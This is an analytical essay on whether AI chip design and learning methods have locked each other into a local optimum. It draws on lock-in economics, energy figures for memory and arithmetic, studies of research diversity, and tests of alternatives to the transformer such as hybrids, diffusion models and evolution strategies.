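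Those figures depend heavily on reusing input the system had already processed and stored. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of input was stored this way, leaving about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip handled 929,600 input tokens per second including the stored ones, but only 26,030 new ones. These results show that Ascend chips can run a large commercial service. DeepSeek's released code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell, but without matching figures for Blackwell, the results can't show which chip serves the model better.

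### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic publish much less about their largest models than DeepSeek does, so their designs are harder to trace to their chips. The known incentives to fit a model to its chip concern details, such as the width of attention heads. Google also connects TPUs directly in groups of up to thousands, rather than in machines of eight, so it has less reason to adopt a routing limit like V3's.

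Anthropic is unusual in having to make its models work on three companies' chips. This could free it from the preferences of any one chip maker, but it could also restrict its choices. An operation that runs well only on TPUs would slow the model down on Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. DeepSeek faced the same problem on a small scale when it chose MXFP4 over more accurate formats. A laboratory with many kinds of chip has a reason to favour operations that run well on all of them, the most important of which is dense matrix multiplication.

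### Why they all build transformers

Despite their different chips, all these laboratories build transformers. DeepSeek kept the basic design through V4 and V4.1, and StepFun built Step-3 on it. The Gemini models are transformers too, and Anthropic describes Claude as one in its published research on the model's inner workings.

The chips are too similar to test whether this is because the transformer is the best design on any hardware. All of them are built around matrix multiplication. The Ascend 950 that Shan and Patel examined has 28 cores for matrices and 56 for other arithmetic, much as a GPU divides work between tensor cores and ordinary cores. Export controls changed how fast Chinese laboratories' chips could multiply matrices and move data, and laboratories responded by changing their attention, routing and number formats. But the controls did not give anyone a chip that was good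 at a completely different kind of calculation.

The laboratories also learn from one another. StepFun based its experts partly on DeepSeek's, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention. Their models would probably be similar even if chips had no influence, because copying a design that works is cheaper and safer than inventing one.

V4.1 Flash shows that a laboratory can move partly away from matrix multiplication without a new chip. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, it has 196 billion in a component called Engram, which uses the last two, three or four tokens to look up rows in large tables. This resembles the large-memory lookups that Dean imagined for a world of cheaper memory. The lookups depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary computer memory while the chip is busy. Engram still feeds its results into a transformer.

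Testing whether different chips lead to entirely different paradigms would require a well-funded laboratory whose chips were poor at matrix multiplication but very good at something else. Chinese laboratories might have provided this test if Huawei had developed a radically different chip. But Huawei needed to sell its chips to customers who wanted to run transformers.

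## Can steady improvement on both sides end in a local optimum?

Huawei had little to gain from a radically different chip, because its customers had no method that needed one. Researchers likewise have little to gain from a method that no available chip runs well. Both sides can make sensible decisions every time and still end up with a worse combination of chip and method than they could have built together.

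### Two parties and one score

Suppose researchers choose between the current method and a new one, while chip makers choose between the current chip and a new one. Both want to raise the same score, such as useful results per dollar, and that score depends on the method and the chip together. In reality each side has its own goals, but chip makers sell more when their customers get better results.

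| | Current chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Current method | 10 | 3 |
| New method | 4 | 14 |

Researchers and chip makers take turns, and each side changes its choice only if the score rises. They start with a score of 10. If only the researchers switch, the score falls to 4, and if only the chip makers switch, it falls to 3, so neither side does. Their current pair of choices is a local optimum, even though switching both would raise the score to 14.

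The turn-taking always stops, because the score never falls and there are only four combinations. Where it stops can depend on who goes first. If the new method were in use on the current chip, for a score of 4, researchers moving first would switch back to the current method and reach 10, while chip makers moving first would build the new chip and reach 14.

If the 14 were an 8, the current pair would be the best one available, but everybody would behave as before, because researchers would still see a drop to 4 and chip makers a drop to 3. That laboratories keep running transformers on matrix multiplication chips is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of a better pair. Failed experiments on one side don't settle the question either. Researchers learn only about the 4 from a capsule network that runs slowly on a GPU, and only about the 3 from a transformer that runs badly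 on a neuromorphic chip. To learn the fourth number, somebody has to build or simulate the new method and the new chip together.

A company that controls both sides, as Google does, can change them together. Suppose the scores are yearly profits and switching both sides costs 10. If the switch raises yearly profit from 10 to 14, the company recovers the cost in two and a half years, within the three years that Hooker's rule requires. If the switch costs 20, recovering the cost takes five years, and the company may be right to keep its current pair even if it knows that the other is better.

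The company also has to decide without knowing whether the last number is 14 or 8. Switching costs 10 either way, and success would bring in 20 over five years, so the switch is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 50%. If a prototype costing 1 could reveal the answer first, a chance of just over 10% would justify building it. Cheaper chip design and better simulation can therefore help a field out of a local optimum even if switching stays expensive.

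### Gradual ways out

Real methods and chips can change gradually, but small steps aren't always enough. Suppose each side can mix old and new, and the score of a mixture is a weighted average of the four numbers in the table. If both sides move together in small steps, the score first falls to about 7.5. It returns to 10 only when both sides are more than three-quarters of the way to the new pair.

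Gradual change works better when it raises one of the low numbers. Dao and Gu did this when they redesigned Mamba to use tensor cores. If a redesign lifts the new method from 4 to 11 on the current chip, researchers will switch without any help, and chip makers then have a reason to follow. But the redesigned method may no longer be the one that would have scored 14. Dao and Gu dropped Mamba's separate decay factors to make Mamba-2 fit the chip, and engineers designing a chip for Mamba-2 would have no reason to support those factors.

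Chip makers can raise the 3 by adding new features while keeping the old ones. Google's SparseCores take up only about 5% of the chip, so customers who didn't need them lost little. A third group may also pay for the new chip for its own reasons, as gamers did with the GPU, which left researchers with only one move to make.

The current pair of chips and learning methods keeps improving in the meantime. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* describes people who choose repeatedly between an old and a new technology, each of which works better when others use it too. The model has two stable outcomes, with sudden shifts between them. A shift comes sooner if the new technology improves faster than the old one, and later if resistance to switching is stronger.

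In AI, most of the money for improvement goes to the method people already use. If that spending raised the current pair's score by 20% a year, the score would pass 14 in two years. The field would then be better off than if it had switched and stopped improving. It might still be worse off than if it had switched and spent the same money on the new pair, but nobody can observe that outcome.

### Increasing returns, from keyboards to reactors

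Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of his influential 1989 article, modeled competition between two such technologies. In his model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that offers them more at that moment.

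Suppose every buyer naturally prefers one of two technologies, A or B, by 2 points, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Once A is more than 20 sales ahead, its lead outweighs the preference of buyers who naturally favour B, and everyone chooses A from then on. The same applies to B. With these numbers, chance alone produces a decisive lead after about 440 sales on average, and either technology can win.

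Arthur concludes that the result in such markets may be inefficient, that nobody can predict it from supply and demand, that small subsidies may not change it, and that early accidents don't average out over time. If returns diminish instead, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, the two technologies share the market and early accidents stop mattering.

His model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that buyers can't wait, that they gain nothing from later buyers, and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win the market. Learning methods fit this last assumption fairly well, because researchers publish them and anyone can use them, but chips don't fit it at all.

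The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop its metal arms from jamming. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 of these typewriters. Rival machines without this problem soon appeared, and some had a layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But when touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, people learned it on QWERTY. Between 1895 and 1905, the main rivals began to offer QWERTY as well.

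David identifies three conditions that led to this result, and AI has versions of all of them:

- **The parts had to match.** A typewriter was worth more if typists knew its layout. A chip is worth more if kernels exist for it.
- **Costs fell with use.** Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers. Each new customer helps pay for a chip's design and software.
- **Investments were hard to reverse.** Typists couldn't easily relearn the keys. Programmers can't easily move years of CUDA code and experience to another system.

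In David's account, keyboards became cheap to change while typists became expensive to retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the people. In AI, hardware changes more slowly than methods, so methods have more opportunities to adapt to chips than chips have to adapt to methods. AI agents that write kernels also weaken David's third condition, since they make old code easier to abandon.

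Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applies the theory to a technology with much larger fixed costs. Light water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, dominate the market although people consider them inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes this largely to their early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had wanted them for submarines, so power companies inherited a design the Navy had already paid to improve, much as neural network researchers inherited the GPU. According to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate early in civilian nuclear power, but light water reactors still lead decades after Cowan's study. Their long success doesn't show whether they were a bad choice, because the rival designs never received the same development. Comparing the transformer with less popular methods is difficult for the same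 reason.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the leading critics of these examples, object that nobody has shown the losing technology to be better. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the rival Dvorak layout. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days, and had quoted an Apple advertisement that promised typing 20% to 40% faster. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of only 2% to 6%, so many typists could reasonably decide that retraining wasn't worth the trouble.

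In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis also set out what a critic of lock-in has to prove. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the effect of early choices on later ones.

| Degree | What happened | Do they count it as inefficient? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists, but the alternatives were no better | No |
| Second | The choice turned out to be worse, but nobody could have known at the time | No |
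| Third | People knew, or could have found out, about a better option that was worth its cost, and still didn't take it | Yes |

A country's choice of which side of the road to drive on is a first-degree case. In a third-degree case, the better option must also be worth switching to after counting every cost of the switch, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. A method and chip that together score 14 but cost too much to reach would not be a third-degree case.

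They argue that third-degree cases are rare because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes better once more than 30 people have adopted it. If nobody looks ahead, everyone chooses A. But a company that owned B could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to choose it, then recover the money from later adopters.

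Their main historical example is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which could hold a whole film. It began outselling Betamax in the United States within months of its launch there, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax lost despite its early lead because buyers preferred VHS. But buyers in a shop could easily see the advantage of a longer tape, whereas a new learning method may show its advantage only after years of engineering and a very expensive training run.

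By this standard, the long neglect of neural networks was mostly second-degree. Some researchers believed in them, but the computers of 1990 were too weak for researchers to show what large networks could do. If the transformer has prevailed over alternatives that would have worked just as well, its dominance is first-degree and does no harm.

There is a third-degree error today only if somebody knows of a better combination of method and chip, or could find one at reasonable cost. Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete combination of this kind. Engineers know of smaller improvements that chips prevent them from using, such as DeepSeek's LogFMT number format. Failing to support LogFMT would count as an error only if the circuits to convert it quickly were worth the space they take up on the chip.

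Some critics of the current approach claim more broadly that another method would have won with the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a similar claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if manufacturers had spent the whole twentieth century improving batteries. They point out that nobody can give a real example of such a loss or disprove one.

Their standard is hard to apply to research, though, because research is supposed to produce knowledge about the alternatives. If nobody tries a method, its merits remain unknown, and any loss counts as second-degree. Cowan dealt with this problem in a 1991 model in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Users try too few alternatives because most of the benefit of an experiment goes to other people. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a third-degree error, since a planner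 could arrange more experiments.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of which AI experiments companies would neglect. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend $700 billion in 2026 during the boom in AI data centres, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Overton, 2026). Suppose a new combination of method and chip could save 20% of that, or $140 billion a year, and testing it would cost $1 billion. Counting only one year of savings, the test is worthwhile for the four companies together if its chance of success is above 0.7%. A company responsible for a quarter of the spending would save $35 billion, so it would need a chance of about 3%. A startup that could collect only $2 billion before others copied the idea would need a 50% chance.

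The largest companies therefore have most of the incentive they need to explore, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis. But on these figures they would still turn down experiments with a 1% or 2% chance of success, and many unusual ideas probably have odds that low. The strongest argument that AI is making an avoidable mistake is that companies fund too few of these experiments. That argument holds even if no one knows in advance which method would win.

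### The energy argument for dense arithmetic

Physics offers some evidence about the missing number in the table before anyone builds the new chip and method. If physical limits force every efficient computer to work much like a GPU, methods that don't suit GPUs will do badly on any chip.

The argument starts from the energy needed to fetch a number from memory. HBM3e, the fast memory used with recent GPUs, takes 3.44 picojoules per bit, according to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip. A 16-bit parameter therefore takes about 55 picojoules to fetch. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts one 32-bit arithmetic operation on a 7-nanometre chip at 1.31 picojoules, and 16-bit arithmetic takes even less. A chip can spread the cost of fetching by using the number several times:

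energy per use = (energy to fetch ÷ number of uses) + energy for arithmetic

The total falls from about 56 picojoules if the chip uses the parameter once to 1.5 if it uses it 256 times. Dense matrix multiplication allows this reuse whenever many rows are multiplied by the same table. The roofline model shows that reuse saves time. This formula shows that it also saves energy, which would still be a reason for reuse on a chip with unlimited memory bandwidth.

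The next table shows how many times a chip must use a 16-bit number before the arithmetic takes as much energy as fetching it from memory. It combines memory figures from Overton and *RPU* with the 1.31 picojoules above, and assumes that fetching 16 bits takes a quarter of the energy of fetching a 64-bit word.

| Where the chip stores the number | Energy to fetch it (picojoules) | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|
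| Small memory on the chip (8 kilobytes) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| HBM3e | 55 | 42 |
| HBM2, an older version | 88 | 67 |
| DDR3 or DDR4, ordinary computer memory | 325 | 248 |

As chips have shrunk, the energy needed for a memory access has grown relative to the energy needed for arithmetic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, the energy for a 32-bit operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, while a 64-bit access to DDR3 or DDR4 memory stayed at 1,300 picojoules. An access therefore used about 350 times as much energy as an operation in the older generation and about 990 times as much in the newer one. The growing ratio makes reusing data more worthwhile whatever researchers are working on, so it could have led the field towards matrix multiplication even without a feedback loop.

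This is a strong argument against methods that fetch a lot of data and do little computation on it, but a much weaker one for the transformer in particular. Convolutional networks and the block algorithm in Mamba-2 also reuse their parameters.

The transformer itself does badly by this measure when it writes text for one person. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that fetching the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model from the type of memory used in phones takes 2.24 joules per token. The model's 14 billion arithmetic operations per token would take about 0.018 joules at 1.31 picojoules each, so fetching takes more than 120 times as much energy. Batching solves this problem in a data centre with many users, but not on one person's phone. Transformers are used on phones anyway, which suggests that energy alone does not determine which methods people use.

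Some of the energy used to fetch data is also due to commercial choices, because memory makers have mostly tried to minimise the price per bit. *RPU* models a version of high-bandwidth memory with far less capacity, which would use 1.45 picojoules per bit instead of 3.44. It would cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte but provide about five times as much bandwidth per dollar. The energy needed to move data across a distance is harder to avoid. The same model assumes 0.2 picojoules to move one bit one millimetre inside a memory chip, so moving a 16-bit number that far takes over twice as much energy as a 32-bit operation.

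### Brains and computing inside memory

The brain is a counterexample to the idea that intelligence needs dense matrix multiplication. Hooker observes that human intelligence is both algorithm and machine, inseparable from the brain's estimated 85 billion neurons and their connections. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Each connection stores its own strength, so the brain doesn't have to fetch parameters from a separate memory, and most of its neurons aren't firing at any given moment.

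So a learning system can save energy without reusing each parameter hundreds of times. The limit on distance still applies, though, and most of the brain's connections are short. Those connections also have the advantage of running in three dimensions and growing where they are needed, while a chip is mostly flat and its wires are fixed. A brain serves only one person and nobody can copy its contents, but a data centre can fetch a parameter once and use it for hundreds of customers, which makes a separate memory far less wasteful.

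In-memory computing is meant to gain some of the brain's advantage by doing arithmetic inside or beside the memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* compares a conventional server, which uses 3,000 picojoules to move data and 10 to compute, with a memory chip that can do arithmetic, which uses 150 to move data and 20 to compute. The memory chip uses twice as much energy for the arithmetic, but its total is almost 18 times smaller.

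Moving the arithmetic closer to the memory doesn't remove the energy needed to read it. *Sangam* (2025), a design that joins memory and arithmetic circuits in one package, still uses roughly 80% to 95% of its energy on data access when it runs language models. Its arithmetic circuits take up only 1.4% of the chip area. A design like this suits work that needs little arithmetic per byte, but would probably fall short of a GPU on large matrix multiplications. A single wafer-sized chip like Cerebras's also shortens the distance, but Golden and colleagues found that it saves communication energy only if the whole model fits on one wafer.

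These alternatives show that a computer can be efficient without heavy reuse of data, but not that a learning method designed for such a computer would outperform the transformer. Researchers don't fully understand how brains learn, and engineers test in-memory chips mainly on existing language models.

The demand for language models could still make hardware better suited to other methods. Suppose a recurrent network uses each parameter 8 times per fetch from memory, while a well-batched transformer uses each one 256 times. With HBM3e, the recurrent network needs 5.4 times as much energy per use as the transformer. With the memory in *RPU*, which takes less energy to read, it would need 3 times as much. Companies might buy that memory to make transformers answer faster, and a researcher with a recurrent network would benefit without persuading anyone to build a new chip.

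## Has the search for other learning methods narrowed?

Memory that takes less energy to read would help recurrent networks, but only if somebody is still developing them. Several findings would suggest that researchers have narrowed their search for alternatives:

- Published work covers fewer topics, or researchers spread their attention over them less evenly.
- Promising methods never get a test at large scale.
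- A neglected method wins once it has the same hardware and equally good kernels.

A decline in the diversity of learning methods is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a field also narrows when researchers drop ideas that have failed. Nobody can tell whether an untested method is better or worse than current ones. Researchers could show directly that they had overlooked a better method only if it outperformed current methods in a fair comparison.

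### What researchers publish

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that, by most of their measures, the diversity of AI research topics rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. They used an algorithm to sort AI papers on a preprint site into topics, then measured how evenly the papers covered the topics and how much the topics differed. Their data end in August 2020, before the boom in chatbots.

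Newer studies cover all of computer science and find a decline in the diversity of topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) took ten characteristic keywords from each abstract of 7.18 million papers published since 1990. They calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient had changed little for decades and was 0.26 in 2017, but it rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

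*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pairs of papers overlap in their words and technical terms. Between 2015 and 2025, computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, while papers in physics and mathematics did not. The trend began well before large language models and has slowed slightly since 2021.

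These studies disagree about timing, partly because they measure different things. If AI grows at the expense of databases and theory, computer science as a whole becomes less diverse even if AI research itself becomes more varied. Overlapping vocabulary can also come from a shared format. In biomedicine, much of the apparent decline in diversity disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms, such as licensing notices. They made no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers that followed a standard order of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%.

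Counts from AI conferences avoid the first problem. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" in their keywords until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of the total. AI research became more concentrated, but papers on everything else also nearly doubled over those three years, from about 8,400 to 16,080, because the conferences grew so fast. For a neglected method, the number of people working on it probably matters more than their share of the field.

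Topic counts can miss a narrowing in methods, because a paper about something other than language models may still use a transformer. Software gives some evidence of such a narrowing. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied 55,997 collections of PyTorch code and found that programmers increasingly reuse the same network components across different applications. It also cites figures showing that PyTorch's share of research papers rose from 29% in 2019 to 65% in 2023.

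New methods can still spread quickly. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, went from almost no conference papers before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. Their networks consist mostly of dense matrix multiplications and convolutions, which GPUs already ran well, an advantage that many unusual methods lack.

### Chips, money or merit?

Lu and colleagues link the change in 2017 to the arrival of the transformer. But Nvidia's first tensor cores and Google's second TPU also arrived that year, so we can't use the date to separate the transformer's effect from that of the chips. 2017 is also rather early for either to have changed what most researchers were writing about.

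A method's success alone may be enough to concentrate research in a field. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of frozen molecules, and a feedback loop with AI chips cannot explain that case.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers per topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The five topics that shrank most were classical inference, fairness theory, offline reinforcement learning, the training of deep networks, and graph learning. Two of these may suit GPUs badly, because graph learning involves irregular memory access and some classical inference is sequential. The other three have no obvious problem with GPUs. If chips were the main cause of any narrowing in AI research, most of the declining topics should suit GPUs badly. It is also doubtful that graph learning is in decline,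 because Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in papers on graph neural networks.

Industry money is another possible cause of narrowing. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors covered a less diverse range of topics than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, GPU programming and advertising, and did less on symbolic and evolutionary methods. The contrast was weaker when the researchers compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, although the estimates for single institutions are uncertain.

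Other studies also find that universities do more of the unusual work. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry teams were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, while academic teams tended to publish more novel papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 1.7 million AI papers and found that researchers who move to industry produce less novel work the longer they stay there, according to a literature review, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). This could be because of their employers' goals or the kind of researcher companies hire.

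The influence of chips on research is hard to separate from the influence of money, because money buys chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) offers useful evidence from 5,357 papers on language processing. A tenfold increase in the number of GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, which would raise an average paper's chance from about 2% to 3.5%. A newer generation of GPU made no clear difference. This suggests that the size of the budget matters more than the latest features. But successive generations of GPU suit much the same methods, so the comparison could easily miss a hardware lottery.

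*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, partly attributes the narrowing to shared tools and benchmarks. A researcher who makes a small change to a popular model can easily measure the improvement, whereas a completely new method must immediately compete with methods that have been tuned for years. The paper also calls current language models a local optimum because their errors build up as they write. That argument assumes that models can't notice and correct their own mistakes, but they often do.

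### Sutton's bitter lesson

The main argument that the field narrowed for good reasons comes from Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson." Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. General methods based on search or learning, which improved as computers got faster, eventually outperformed those programs in each field. He expected this to keep happening because computation keeps getting cheaper.

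On this view, how quickly a method improves as models grow matters more than its results in a small experiment. If a new method needs twice as much computation as the transformer for the same quality at every size, it never catches up. If that factor shrinks as models grow, the new method will eventually overtake the transformer. Researchers can't tell from small tests which case applies, and large tests are expensive, so they can easily drop a method too early.

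Sutton's lesson explains the decline of hand-written rules better than it explains the choice of the transformer. State space models, diffusion language models and evolution strategies are also general methods that can use more computation. Sutton doesn't treat language models as proof that he was right. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he objected that they learn by imitating human text rather than from their own experience.

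### Kaiser and Jones

Two of the transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, were on opposite sides of a public debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026. According to Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), Kaiser was to defend the transformer against Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI. Pathway develops a rival to the transformer, and its chief executive was one of the moderators. The winner was to be decided by applause, measured with a "clapometer", so the result would be poor evidence of which design is better.

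Jones had already argued on Machine Learning Street Talk's *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025) that the transformer may have trapped the industry in a rut, because it works so well that researchers concentrate on small changes to it. Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026) reports on a panel in Munich where he described the transformer as an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one. He said that closing the gap with human intelligence will take unplanned research, which the industry avoids. His company, Sakana AI, is developing alternatives to the transformer.

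Kaiser is much more confident in the current approach. In Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, he says a coding tool built on it has made his research ten times as productive. But he is also unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do.

They therefore agree about the possible weakness and differ more on how much further the current approach can go. Jones mainly criticises research culture, not chips. His point about engineering somewhat helps the other side, because if the transformer's achievement was to make training efficient on real machines, its fit with the hardware was part of its merit. To show that the field is stuck, he would also need an alternative that does better, and researchers have now tested several candidates.

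### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

The closest alternatives replace most of a transformer's attention layers with linear attention or state space layers, both of which keep a fixed-size state.

Slow early software held linear attention back. *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, a post by the startup Manifest AI, reports that the first large language models of this type trained more slowly than ordinary transformers, although they needed fewer operations on long texts. Many researchers therefore dismissed the idea. Manifest AI argued that better implementations could make linear attention much faster, and Mamba-2's switch to block matrix multiplication in 2024 supports that.

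Several companies have since released large hybrids. The figures below come from the developers. The attention column counts only layers that mix information between tokens.

| Model | Developer and release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Layers with full attention | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion | 1 in 4 | 15 trillion |
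| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 billion | 1 in 4 | 5.7 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, December 2025 | about 32 billion | over 3 billion | 6 in 29 | 25 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1 in 4 | not published |

These models also differ from older transformers in their data and their experts, so their scores alone don't show what the new layers contributed. Two controlled comparisons measured that contribution. In 2024 Nvidia trained a transformer and a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Moonshot AI later trained Kimi Linear, also a hybrid, and a version with full attention on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same settings. Kimi Linear did better overall and could generate text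 up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

MiniMax, by contrast, went back to full attention. Its M1 model used full attention in only one of every eight layers, but M2, in October 2025, used it in all of them. The developers said their hybrid models had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also said the software for linear attention was less mature, for instance in how it handled low precision and reused text already processed. The immature software is the kind of disadvantage Hooker described, but the weakness in reasoning concerns the method itself.

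Hybrid models have still been tested fairly, and they have often come out ahead. Even Nvidia now builds them, though its tensor cores and exponential circuits suit attention well. It is therefore hard to argue that the feedback loop has kept researchers from making any substantial change to the transformer. But the hybrids did need an algorithm that computes mostly through matrix multiplications.

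### Models without attention

Purely recurrent models have done less well. In Nvidia's comparison, pure Mamba-2 matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on those that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A 2024 recurrent model featured by Latent Space reached 99% of a transformer's quality with 360 million parameters and 96% with 1.3 billion. Under Sutton's argument, a gap that grows with scale would count against a method, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as the larger model was also trained on more text.

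The same work points to a reason that has little to do with chips. A model with a fixed-size state has to select what to store before it processes the later text that determines what is needed. When the researchers repeated the context in the prompt, so that the model could process it again after seeing what followed, the average score of 16 recurrent models rose by 11 points. On an H100, processing the doubled text was still 11.9 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2.

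Purely recurrent models have therefore done worse on recall in reasonably fair comparisons, which used the same text and models with similar numbers of parameters. A faster chip would not have changed these models' scores, but it might change the outcome by making models with a much larger state practical.

Brumby-14B, which Manifest AI released in October 2025, seems to show that a large model can work without attention. It replaces every attention layer with a recurrent one called power retention. The company reported that training took 60 hours on 32 H100s and cost about $4,000. The model scored close to similar transformers on many tests, with better results in mathematics than in general knowledge.

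But Manifest AI started Brumby from the parameters of Qwen3-14B, a transformer that Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Alibaba's training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even at their peak speed, 32 H100s could do only about 7 × 10²¹ in 60 hours, or 0.2% as many. Brumby shows that a recurrent network can take over most of what a transformer has learned, but not whether it could have learned the same things from scratch.

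Conversion is still a useful way to avoid expensive tests. For a few thousand dollars, a small company can find out whether its layer works in a model with 14 billion parameters. But conversion mostly helps methods that are already similar to transformers, because they have to inherit a transformer's parameters.

### Diffusion language models

A standard language model writes one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden, predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and repeats. The network inside is usually still a transformer.

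Current chips suit this method well. When a B200 serves one user, processing 32 tokens at a time instead of one raises the limit on its arithmetic speed from 0.36% to 11% of its peak. The method processes the same positions repeatedly, so part of the gain goes into extra arithmetic, but this arithmetic uses circuits that would otherwise be idle.

Researchers in China released LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, in early 2025. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 130,000 H800 GPU-hours. It scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers also compared models trained with their method to standard models trained on the same data, using up to about 10²³ operations for training, and found similar results on six tasks.

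An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers was less favourable to diffusion. Their diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as standard ones to predict text equally well, and this factor stayed roughly constant as the models grew. It may exaggerate the difference, because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's prediction error.

By the end of 2025, the diffusion model LLaDA2.0 had reached 100 billion parameters, but its developers converted it from a standard model, much as Manifest AI did with Brumby. Diffusion has been fairly tested at moderate size. It is competitive on tasks but probably at a disadvantage in training, so if standard models stay ahead, unsuitable chips will be a poor explanation.

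### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the network, changes each copy's parameters at random, scores the copies on a task and adjusts the original's parameters towards the changes that scored well. The method doesn't require the network's functions to be smooth, so it could train networks whose units switch on and off.

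On a GPU, the simplest version is extremely slow, because every copy has its own tables of parameters and batching can't help.

EGGROLL, which a group led by Oxford researchers published in November 2025, solves this with a restriction. For a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it builds each random change from one column *a* and one row *b*. A copy's output for an input row *x* is then

x(W + ab) = xW + (x · a)b

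All the copies share W, so the chip can calculate xW for all of them in one dense matrix multiplication. Applying each copy's own change takes only about 16,000 operations per copy, compared with 34 million for xW. Storing each change takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The developers reported that the method trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as the simple version did, and reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference. They used it to fine-tune existing language models and to train a small recurrent one from scratch using only integer arithmetic.

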